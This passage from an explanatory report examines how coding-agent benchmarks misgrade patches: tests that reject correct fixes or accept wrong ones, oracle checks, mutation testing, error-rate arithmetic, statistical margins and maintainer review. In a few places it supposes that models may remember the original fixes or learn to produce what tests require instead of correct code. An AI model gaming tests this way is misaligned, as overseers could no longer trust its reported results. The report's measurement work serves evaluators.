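METR's sample was small and not random. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, and the study covered only three of Verified's 12 projects and left out Django, SymPy and pylint. But chance alone can't explain the gap, because if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 19%, let alone 59%.

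The two organizations also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for faults in a task's tests or prompt, whereas METR's maintainers assessed particular patches. A test that requires an arbitrary function name is faulty no matter what agents submit, but if an agent's patch also contains a real bug, rejecting the patch is still correct. The maintainers also applied a higher standard. They asked whether they would merge the patch, and when METR showed them the original human fixes, they accepted only 68%. A patch that solved the issue with untidy code could therefore count as correctly rejected. So most of the hard tasks in Verified could be faulty even if most of the patches the maintainers saw deserved to fail.

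Reviewers also differ over how much a developer should infer from an issue. Brand and Denain examined one issue that describes a problem with negative hours, while its tests also check negative minutes. They counted this as a fault because they were deliberately strict, but another reviewer might expect a competent developer to think of minutes.

Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether tasks were faulty, and also changed the tests and regraded old patches. They first checked the judges on 206 tasks already classified as faulty or sound based on earlier evidence. The judges flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones, but these were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones. In the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro's public tasks.

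The researchers then collected patches from the 30 best submissions to Verified's leaderboard. On 108 of the flagged tasks, they found 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but broken nothing else. Without seeing any agent's patch, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the prompt didn't support. The new tests still had to accept the gold patch and reject the unfixed code. 61% of the failed patches passed the new tests.

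In one of these tasks, a user files an issue asking pylint to store its data in the folder that a common standard recommends, and names that folder. The original test requires a different folder. All 30 submissions failed that test but passed the relaxed one. However, the relaxed test would also accept some folders that the issue gives no reason to use.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones, most of them on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

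About 35% of the 30 submissions' failures were patches that passed after the flagged tests were relaxed. This is a share of rejected patches, so it is closer to METR's measure than OpenAI's share of tasks is. It is still far higher than 3.7%, probably because the relaxed tests are sometimes too lenient and METR's maintainers were strict. The true share of rejected patches that are correct may well lie between the two figures and would depend on the model, since weaker models make more real mistakes.

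### Checking the verifier with the reference solution

Some correct solutions fail because of the test environment, even when the tests are fair. A software library may be missing, or a test may give different results from one run to the next. Benchmark makers can look for such faults with an oracle check, which runs each task's gold patch through the verifier as if an agent had submitted it, and every gold patch should pass.

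The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) applies the oracle check to FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks that each ask for a new feature in a Python project. Over five runs, the reference solutions passed an average of 37.31% of the tasks. Tasks from one project, Conan, made up about a third of the benchmark and failed in every run, apparently because of a faulty build setting. Any agent's score would have been meaningless while the reference solutions were failing most of the tasks.

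The researchers first repaired missing or incompatible software in the test environments, which raised the average to 83.33%. The same repairs raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.03%. But the results were still unstable, with only 66 of the 156 tasks passing in all 20 runs. Keeping only the 112 tasks that had passed in all five earlier runs brought the average to 98.66%, but removed more than a quarter of the benchmark.

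They then moved all 156 tasks to Harbor, a platform for running agents on benchmarks, and worked through the remaining causes of failure. They ran whole test files and extracted the needed results, because some tests failed when run individually. They also separated tests that interfered with one another, installed missing modules and adjusted the memory for each task. After these changes, the gold patches passed 95.19% of the tasks. The final version leaves out one task and 0.2% of the test cases, and the gold patches' pass rate on it averaged 99.81% over ten runs.

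Whether a gold patch passes can also depend on the setup in which it is tested. On its company network, the Centre for Software Excellence at first got the gold patches to pass on only 454 of Verified's 500 tasks, and on 481 after downloading the official environments again. On an unrestricted network, 491 passed in all ten runs, two passed in nine, and seven always failed. METR reports that all the gold patches passed in its setup. Some evaluators leave out tasks that don't work on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports scores on 484 tasks and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. At least one agent had solved 11 of Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks in someone else's setup, so the fault for those 11 lay in Epoch AI's environment rather than in the tasks.

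A perfect oracle result doesn't show that the tests are fair. The gold patch for pylint-4551 passes because it contains the function that the tests import. The oracle check also doesn't reveal every problem with the grading program. In one task from Pro, a correct solution has to update an example settings file that the hidden test patch also changes. When an agent edited that file, the grading program couldn't apply the test patch, and the agent failed. According to Dan and colleagues, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 across the benchmark failed because of conflicts like this.

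### Changing the test or changing the prompt

Reviewers who find an overspecified test can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the prompt. Loosening the test lets agents choose their own solution, but it may also let wrong solutions pass, as happened in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment. Adding the requirement avoids that risk but leaves the agent with less to work out.

Dan and colleagues fixed mismatches between prompts and hidden tests by changing only the prompts. Each prompt had to describe the behavior the tests checked, without explaining how the gold patch produced it. Most repairs added only an exact value, a piece of text, an order or the form of a function call. They discarded 22 tasks that couldn't be repaired this way, for example because the test checked how the gold patch happened to be written and stating that would have given away the solution.

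Adding too much detail to a prompt gives away parts of the solution or the tests. In Pro's original version, one prompt from tutanota, an email program, specified which block of code to change inside which function. Dan and colleagues rewrote it to describe only which error the program should report. They made similar repairs to 17 other tasks with the same fault.

Each rewritten prompt was given to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and the change was kept only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than running the gold patch, because the engineer doesn't know the details of the original fix. But a single success shows only that the prompt is sufficient for one person's approach. Several engineers working separately would be more likely to find a correct solution that the tests still reject.

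## Tests that accept wrong solutions

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a patch that gives wrong results for other inputs can still pass. OpenAI's audit of Pro classified such gaps as low coverage, but most of the evidence about wrong patches that pass because of them comes from Verified.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the task was to make it handle missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two resulting lists differ in length. If a table has ten rows and only x is missing in two of them, the lists have eight and ten values, and the function fails. The benchmark's test has the same number of missing values in x and y, so the error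 never occurs and the patch passes.

Even a test that runs every line can miss a mistake if it doesn't check the result closely enough. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to Django's Paginator, which splits a long list into pages. Looping over a Paginator should produce Page objects, but the test converts the result to a list and compares only the contents, so a patch that produced plain lists would pass.

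To find wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests, researchers read the patches, run more tests on them, or compare their behavior with that of the gold patch.

### Reading the patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) studied SWE-agent running on GPT-4. SWE-agent was then the highest-ranked open-source agent on the SWE-bench leaderboard, which credited it with solving 286 of the 2,294 tasks (12.47%). According to the logs, every test passed for 251 of these tasks. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the 251 patches with the gold patch and the issue.

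The researchers attributed 78 of the 251 passes (31.08%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. For another 82 (32.67%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The researchers judged the remaining 91 correct, including 15 that handled more cases than the gold patch. These are shares of one agent's passing patches, so they don't show how many of the benchmark's tasks have weak tests.

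Excluding both the copied solutions and the patches that passed weak tests leaves 91 patches and lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Much of that drop is unrelated to the tests, because a copied solution can be correct. Removing only the 78 patches that passed weak tests would leave 173, or 7.5%. Some of the 82 patches classed as copied may not be copies, since SWE-bench normally gives the agent the issue without the later comments.

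On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent passed 112 tasks, but 25 of its passing patches (22%) were wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's screening had targeted a different fault, tests that reject valid solutions.

Checking patches by reading them is slow, and reviewers make mistakes. One of the patches that Aleithan and colleagues called wrong was meant to let programmers reverse Django's OrderedSet, which keeps its items in a dictionary. They write that the gold patch reverses the entire dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses only the keys. But since version 3.8, Python has reversed a dictionary by going through its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should give the same result.

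A fix can be correct even if it changes different parts of the code from the developers' own fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed in form from the developers' patches, and some of these changed different parts of the code. It also reviews a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62.4%).

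### Running more tests

SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other tests would have caught. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on the 877 patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) that had passed in SWE-bench Verified. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passed, excluding unreliable tests and tests of code formatting.

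By this standard, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong, and the three agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. In one Django task, CodeStory's patch encoded session data in a way incompatible with the project's existing decoding function. These tests were already in the repositories, so running them takes only computing time.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests. The model received the issue and the original tests and narrowed down where new tests belonged, first to a few files, then to functions, then to lines. The researchers ran its tests on the gold patch and on patches from the leaderboard. Whenever the results differed, two researchers checked whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. The method works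 only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the gold patch.

The researchers also found a bug in the program that reads the test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Fixing the bug revealed 79 patches in Verified that had passed but should have failed.

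Together, the new tests and the repaired log reader changed 11 of the 45 positions (24.4%) on Verified's December 2024 leaderboard. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, they changed 18 of 44. These figures don't show how many positions the new tests alone would have changed. The underlying score changes were small. The top agent, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up, devlo, fell from 54.2% to 53.6%.

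### Comparing a patch with the reference solution

An agent's patch can pass all of a project's tests and still behave differently from the gold patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu built a tool called PatchDiff to find these differences. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches and one of these functions at a time, up to a total of ten, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each patch to remove tests that give inconsistent results.

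PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had shown no problems when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. But a difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy's Point2D, which creates a point in the plane and should reject imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation turned off, Point2D rejected ordinary coordinates too. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which solves the user's problem but also lets imaginary coordinates through.

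One undecided case involved a bug that stopped users from saving figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. CodeStory's patch saves a figure without its canvas, the object that displays it, and leaves the canvas empty when the user loads the figure again. With the gold patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change in the gold patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used inputs for which the program has no defined behavior. The gold patch can also be wrong, since developers later had to correct some of the merged fixes in Verified.

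Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the 22 wrong patches that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong, and that this raised the agents' scores by about six points. They assume that the 77 patches are typical of the 260, and they count every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of this uncertainty comes from vague issues, and better testing tools can't remove it.

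### Inputs that can't expose a mistake

In KernelBench, models write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The verifier feeds random inputs to the model's kernel and to a reference version and compares the outputs. A computer can generate any number of inputs, but the test is thorough only if they also differ in ways that can expose a faulty kernel.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function called relu, which is common in neural networks:

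relu(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A kernel that ignores its input and always returns 0 would therefore pass a million tests with random negative numbers, but a single test with a positive number would catch the error.

Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its test inputs varied too little. They recommend adding edge cases and inputs to which the output is sensitive, and varying the range of values, the data types and the memory layout. For instance, a kernel written for matrices stored row by row may fail on one stored column by column.

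### Using wrong patches to improve the tests

Mutation testing is a systematic way to find what a test suite misses. Researchers introduce small errors into a correct program and run the tests. If a faulty version passes, the tests don't check the behavior that the error changed.

Li and colleagues made faulty versions of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified. They used fixed rules, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and asked GPT-5 mini for versions that a developer might write by mistake. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one faulty version passed all the tests. GPT-5 mini had been shown the tests and was used to produce faulty patches that would pass them, so the result doesn't mean that agents had submitted wrong patches for 77% of the tasks.

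The researchers then had the model write tests that the gold patch passes and a faulty version fails. They kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. One of the tests caught an incomplete patch for Django's escape function, which makes text safe to show on a web page. Fixing the issue changes the format of escape's output, which a second function, urlize, has to read when it turns web addresses into links. ByteDance's agent Trae updated only escape, which was the only function the original test checked.

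*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) combined faulty versions of the code with tests aimed at lines that the existing tests never ran. Its tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The gap between the two methods suggests that the number of known false passes depends as much on how they are searched for as on the agents.

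A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and agents' scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.46 points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified. But the Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

### Do stricter tests reject more correct solutions?

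For a fixed set of patches, adding a test can't increase the number that pass. Each newly rejected patch is either a wrong solution that previously passed or a correct one that is now falsely rejected. Stricter tests therefore can't reduce false rejections and may add to them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some peculiarity of the gold patch. They call this a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches the tests would reject. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating their main results. The 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, about twice their share of the benchmark, so some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

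A Django example from Yu, Cao and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether a patch is wrong. The issue asks for a different way of passing the database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, while 25 agents' patches don't, and those patches fail if the password is a number. The original test used only a text password. The stricter test catches a real crash, but the request as they summarize it doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but had no category for patches that were actually correct.

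Wu and colleagues describe an older study of 638 patches for bugs in Java programs that comes closer to measuring both how often generated tests catch wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. The tests flagged 274 (about 72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labeled wrong, and 16 of the 257 labeled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong, so the tests rejected six correct patches, or about 2% of the correct ones. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to GitHub issues, which often don't fully specify the correct behavior.

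Researchers can make tests less dependent on one solution without weakening them. Li and colleagues rewrote each gold patch without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, and discarded any new test that a rewritten version failed. This removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that require incidental behavior, such as the exact wording of an error message, because every rewritten version still has that behavior. Li and colleagues relied on a language model's judgment for those tests.

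*VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates verifiers written by AI agents, includes an example showing that a verifier can reject wrong solutions without also rejecting correct ones. Two agents each wrote a verifier for the same Django task, and both verifiers rejected all ten wrong solutions. One accepted all four correct solutions, while the other rejected all four for changing a file that the task allowed them to change.

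Writing tests from the requirements instead of the gold patch should help, but it requires care. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for video-game programming, takes this approach and links 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to the requirement each one checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuild old software, reports 28 faults in its own verifier, including 24 that caused false rejections and two that caused false passes. One false pass occurred because the criteria gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. Only 12 of the 13 circuit designs had to pass, so a submission with one provably wrong design was accepted.

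*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, has a rule for the undecided cases. Anyone who reports a false pass must supply a test that the patch fails, cite the sentence in the task that requires the behavior, and explain why the original tests missed it. A patch doesn't count as wrong merely because it differs from the gold patch. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), of the software company Tessl, propose in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that benchmark makers declare in advance which of the gold patch's behaviors are required and which are incidental.

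Researchers can also check test suites by running them on many patches already labeled correct or incorrect. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) does this for test suites written by language models, using 82,579 patches across 619 tasks. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch for 59.29% of the tasks, but its tests also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9.21%. But the labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, so a generated test is penalized when it correctly rejects a bad patch that the official tests accepted.

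## How grading errors and small samples distort a score

False rejections lower a pass rate and false passes raise it. The net effect depends on how common each error is and how often the agent is right. Let T be the share of attempts that are really correct, s the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The benchmark then reports a pass rate P:

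P = sT + f(1 − T)

Here sT is the correct work that passed and f(1 − T) is the wrong work that passed. Anyone who knows s and f can work back to the true rate:

T = (P − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate from an imperfect test how many people have a disease. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

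### What happens to the gap between two models

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that really solves 40% of the tasks scores 48%, and one that solves 80% scores 76%. The weaker agent looks better than it is, the stronger one looks worse, and the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 28 points. Subtracting one agent's pass rate from the other's gives the general rule:

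P₁ − P₂ = (s − f)(T₁ − T₂)

In this example s − f is 0.7, so the measured gap between any two agents is 70% of the true gap. The ranking is still correct, apart from chance, as long as the verifier accepts correct work more often than wrong work.

This rule requires s and f to be the same for both agents, but they may differ. One agent may tend to choose the same function names as the original developers, perhaps because it remembers their code, while another fixes the same bugs in its own way and fails the stricter tests. Suppose the first agent solves 60% of the tasks and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions, while the second solves 65% but the verifier accepts only 70% of its correct solutions. If 10% of wrong solutions pass for both, the first agent scores 58% and the second scores 49%, even though the second solves more tasks.

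Fiedler found a large difference of this kind when language models graded answers to biology exam questions. With one judge, s − f was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate, and in biology such a correction ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to coding patches, so an auditor who wants to correct a coding leaderboard has to measure the verifier's errors separately for each model.

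### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In May 2026 Datacurve, the startup that makes DeepSWE, published an audit of the verifiers in SWE-bench Pro and in its own benchmark. VentureBeat reports that the company drew 30 random tasks from each and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved its task. Datacurve reported 8.5% false passes and 24% false rejections on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE.

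VentureBeat reports that Pro's verifiers "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time". This 24%, like the 8.5% for wrong attempts that were accepted, must be a share of all attempts. The two figures add up to 32.5%, which matches VentureBeat's report that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong. If they were shares of the correct and the wrong attempts respectively, the overall error rate would be an average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%.

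A false-rejection rate depends heavily on its denominator. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, 12 of 63 rejections were wrong. That is 19% of rejections, which looks close to Datacurve's figure, but less than 4% of the 338 runs that the auditors could label.

If half of the attempts on Pro passed, Datacurve's figures mean that 41.5% of all attempts were correct and accepted, 8.5% were wrong but accepted, and 24% were correct but rejected. The true success rate is then 65.5%. The verifier accepted 41.5 of every 65.5 correct attempts, so s is about 63%, and 8.5 of every 34.5 wrong ones, so f is about 25%. With these rates, s − f is 0.39, and a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as a gap of about 4 points in their scores. The 50% pass rate is an assumption, but at 40% or 60% the gap in scores would still be 3.8 or 3.4 points.

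The same calculation for DeepSWE gives a gap of 9.7 points. That could help explain why, according to VentureBeat, the same models spread over about 70 points on DeepSWE but only 30 on Pro. DeepSWE is also harder, though. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for Pro, and harder tasks can widen the spread between models regardless of how accurate the verifier is. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, and grading errors are unlikely to account for all of that difference.

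Datacurve has a commercial interest in these results because it was introducing a rival to Pro, but it published its tasks and the agents' full records so others can check them. A more basic problem is that Datacurve counts every disagreement between the verifier and the judge as the verifier's error, although the judge can also be wrong. A judge that accepts plausible patches too readily would produce the same pattern of many false rejections and few false passes. The judge disagreed with DeepSWE's verifiers only 1.4% of the time, which suggests that it isn't generally error-prone. But Datacurve wrote those tasks to have clear requirements, which also makes the patches easier to judge.

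The effective sample is also smaller than 900. One overly strict test can reject all 30 attempts at its task, so the false rejections may come from a few tasks. *VerifierBench* found this pattern in verifiers written by language models: 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. If Pro's errors are concentrated in the same way, the audit is closer to a sample of 30 than of 900, and the 24% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

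In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSWE's verifiers without relying on a judge. They removed one block of changes at a time from each gold patch and graded what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. They nevertheless call DeepSWE's verifiers the strongest of the official ones they examined. Their result is compatible with a false-pass rate of 0.3%, because verifiers can accept incomplete patches that agents rarely submit. But the 0.3% describes ten particular configurations, and a model that makes different mistakes could have a higher rate.

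### How can a model score 80% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken, and noted in the same article that the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Mythos 5 achieved the 80.3%, according to R&D World (2026). If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means it passed 587 and failed 144. In two reviews, OpenAI judged 200 and 249 of the tasks broken. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, Mythos 5 must have passed at least 56 of the 200, or 105 of the 249.

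Some of these were low-coverage tasks, which are too easy to pass and so raise scores. The two reviews put about 30 and 69 tasks in this category, too few to explain the gap. Mythos 5 must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose faults make them harder to pass, perhaps by guessing a missing detail or remembering the merged fix. A score above 70% therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's estimate or, by itself, prove that the model memorized solutions.

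Overly lenient tests may also be more common than OpenAI's count suggests, because its automated filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few of those. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found lenient tests to be the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register on a discussion site with an invitation but no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this.

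The ceiling argument works better against error rates than against counts of broken tasks. A pass rate can't be higher than s, because even an agent that solved every task would have only that share of its work accepted. Datacurve's figures imply that s was at most 74%, whatever the pass rate in its sample, but for Mythos 5 it must be at least 80.3%. The rates also fail for low scores. Deng and colleagues list a score of 16.2% for gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model, and putting that into the formula with an f of 25% gives a true success rate of −22%. The small sample or the judge may explain part of these failures, but they would also be expected if weak models' wrong patches are easier to catch and newer models are better at producing what the tests require. The audit is good evidence that Pro's verifiers made many errors on the models it covered, but its error rates can't be used to correct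 the leaderboard's scores.

### How much a score depends on the choice of tasks

Even with a perfect verifier, a score would be uncertain, because the benchmark's makers could have chosen other tasks of the same kind and an agent might have done better or worse on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool, is then

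SE = √(P(1 − P) / n)

for n tasks attempted once each. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin is 9.2 points for the 113 tasks of DeepSWE and 4.4 points for the 500 of Verified.

The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSWE scores of 75.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The 1.1-point gap between first and third is equivalent to about one task.

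These margins are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the tasks were independent. Many of Verified's tasks come from the same few projects, and an agent that is good at working with Django will tend to do well on all the Django tasks. Miller shows how to adjust for such clusters. In a reading test where many questions shared a passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error.

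### Running the same agent again

An agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on Verified, at two settings each, and repeated every run ten times. Although nothing changed between repeats, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Different machines or time limits would have added more variation.

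Runs still varied at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most likely next word. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change which word that is when two are almost equally likely. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second solved the task.

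Repeating the runs and averaging the results reduces this part of the error, but it leaves the part that comes from the choice of tasks. Miller works through a case in which an agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Running everything four times then halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Applied to the benchmarks discussed here, that gives these 95% margins, in percentage points:

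| Tasks | One run | Four runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (DeepSWE) | ±9.2 | ±6.5 | ±5.3 |
| 500 (Verified) | ±4.4 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 |
| 731 (Pro, public) | ±3.6 | ±2.6 | ±2.1 |

Repetition may help even less on real coding tasks. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 49.1% of Verified's tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. By this estimate, it solved only about 27% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, compared with the two thirds that would have mixed results in Miller's example.

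DeepSWE's leaderboard uses four runs per task and, according to Epoch AI, gives a run-to-run confidence interval. This interval is suitable for predicting the results of rerunning the same 113 tasks, but it is too narrow for a claim about software tasks in general.

Running each task four times also doesn't make every task informative. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, repeatedly picked one of the four published runs for each DeepSWE task and checked how well each task's results tracked models' scores on the full benchmark. Only 22 of the 113 tasks tracked them reasonably consistently when models got partial credit for each new test passed, and only 11 did when tasks were graded pass or fail.

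### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

To compare two agents, it's wasteful to calculate a margin for each and see whether they overlap. Both attempted the same tasks, so a task that both solved or both failed says nothing about which is better. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks on which they differ. If the first agent alone solved b tasks and the second alone solved c, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when, roughly,

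|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

Suppose two agents each score around 75% on Verified, and their results differ on 61 tasks. For the gap between their scores to be statistically significant, one agent has to be ahead by about 16 tasks, or roughly 3 points. Treating their scores as separate samples would require a gap of more than 5 points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied an exact version of this test to the top 30 entries on Verified's July 2026 leaderboard. They compared each entry with the next and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The two entries in a pair typically differed by one task in total solved, but had different results on 61 tasks. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other did not.

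The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. Dropping the shared tasks would widen the gaps between scores without adding evidence, because the paired test already ignores those tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be impractical. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of neighbors near the top.

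Entries further apart are easier to tell from each other. Of the 435 pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly, but only 41 did after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. On the original SWE-bench, which had 2,294 tasks and agents of very different strength, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs could be told apart. A leaderboard can therefore sort agents into a few broad groups even when the exact ranks within them mean little.

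### Why more runs don't correct the verifier

As the number of runs and tasks grows, the observed score approaches sT + f(1 − T), where T is the true solve rate and s and f are the shares of correct and incorrect solutions that pass the tests. This value usually differs from T. In the example based on Datacurve's figures, a thousand runs would precisely measure a pass rate of 50%, although the agent actually solves 65.5% of the tasks. More runs don't remove the error, because a test that imports a function not named in the prompt will reject the same correct solution every time.

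Correcting the score afterwards also increases its uncertainty. The formula for T divides by s − f, so it magnifies any uncertainty in P. With an s − f of 0.39, a margin of 3.6 points on Pro becomes more than 9 points, before counting the uncertainty in s and f.

Grading errors also make sampling error harder to overcome. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two agents is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. If a bad verifier shrinks a 10-point gap to 3.9 points, a benchmark needs between six and seven times as many tasks to detect it. When the verifier's error rates differ enough between two agents to reverse their ranking, as in the example where the better agent scored nine points lower, adding runs and tasks makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

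## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Even an error-free verifier would check only how a program behaves, but maintainers also have to read the code and change it later.

One benchmark task is a small cleanup in a C++ project. The program should print every warning through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds "warning:" and sends the text to the standard error stream. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the right text, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. Under the benchmark's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the patch.

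Passing the tests, meeting the request and being fit to merge are therefore separate standards. Code can meet the request and fail the tests, as happened with pylint-4551. A merge doesn't prove that a patch is correct either, since some of the merged fixes in Verified are faulty.

Tests seldom detect duplicated code. If an agent copies an existing function instead of calling it, the output is correct today, but someone who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other. A patch can also pass the tests while reformatting fifty unrelated files that a reviewer then has to read. Gorinova and colleagues add that tests can miss a poor choice of abstractions or a poor fit with the project's architecture, and argue that an agent can pass every test while making the codebase worse.

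### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results are based on the 265 patches that passed the tests.

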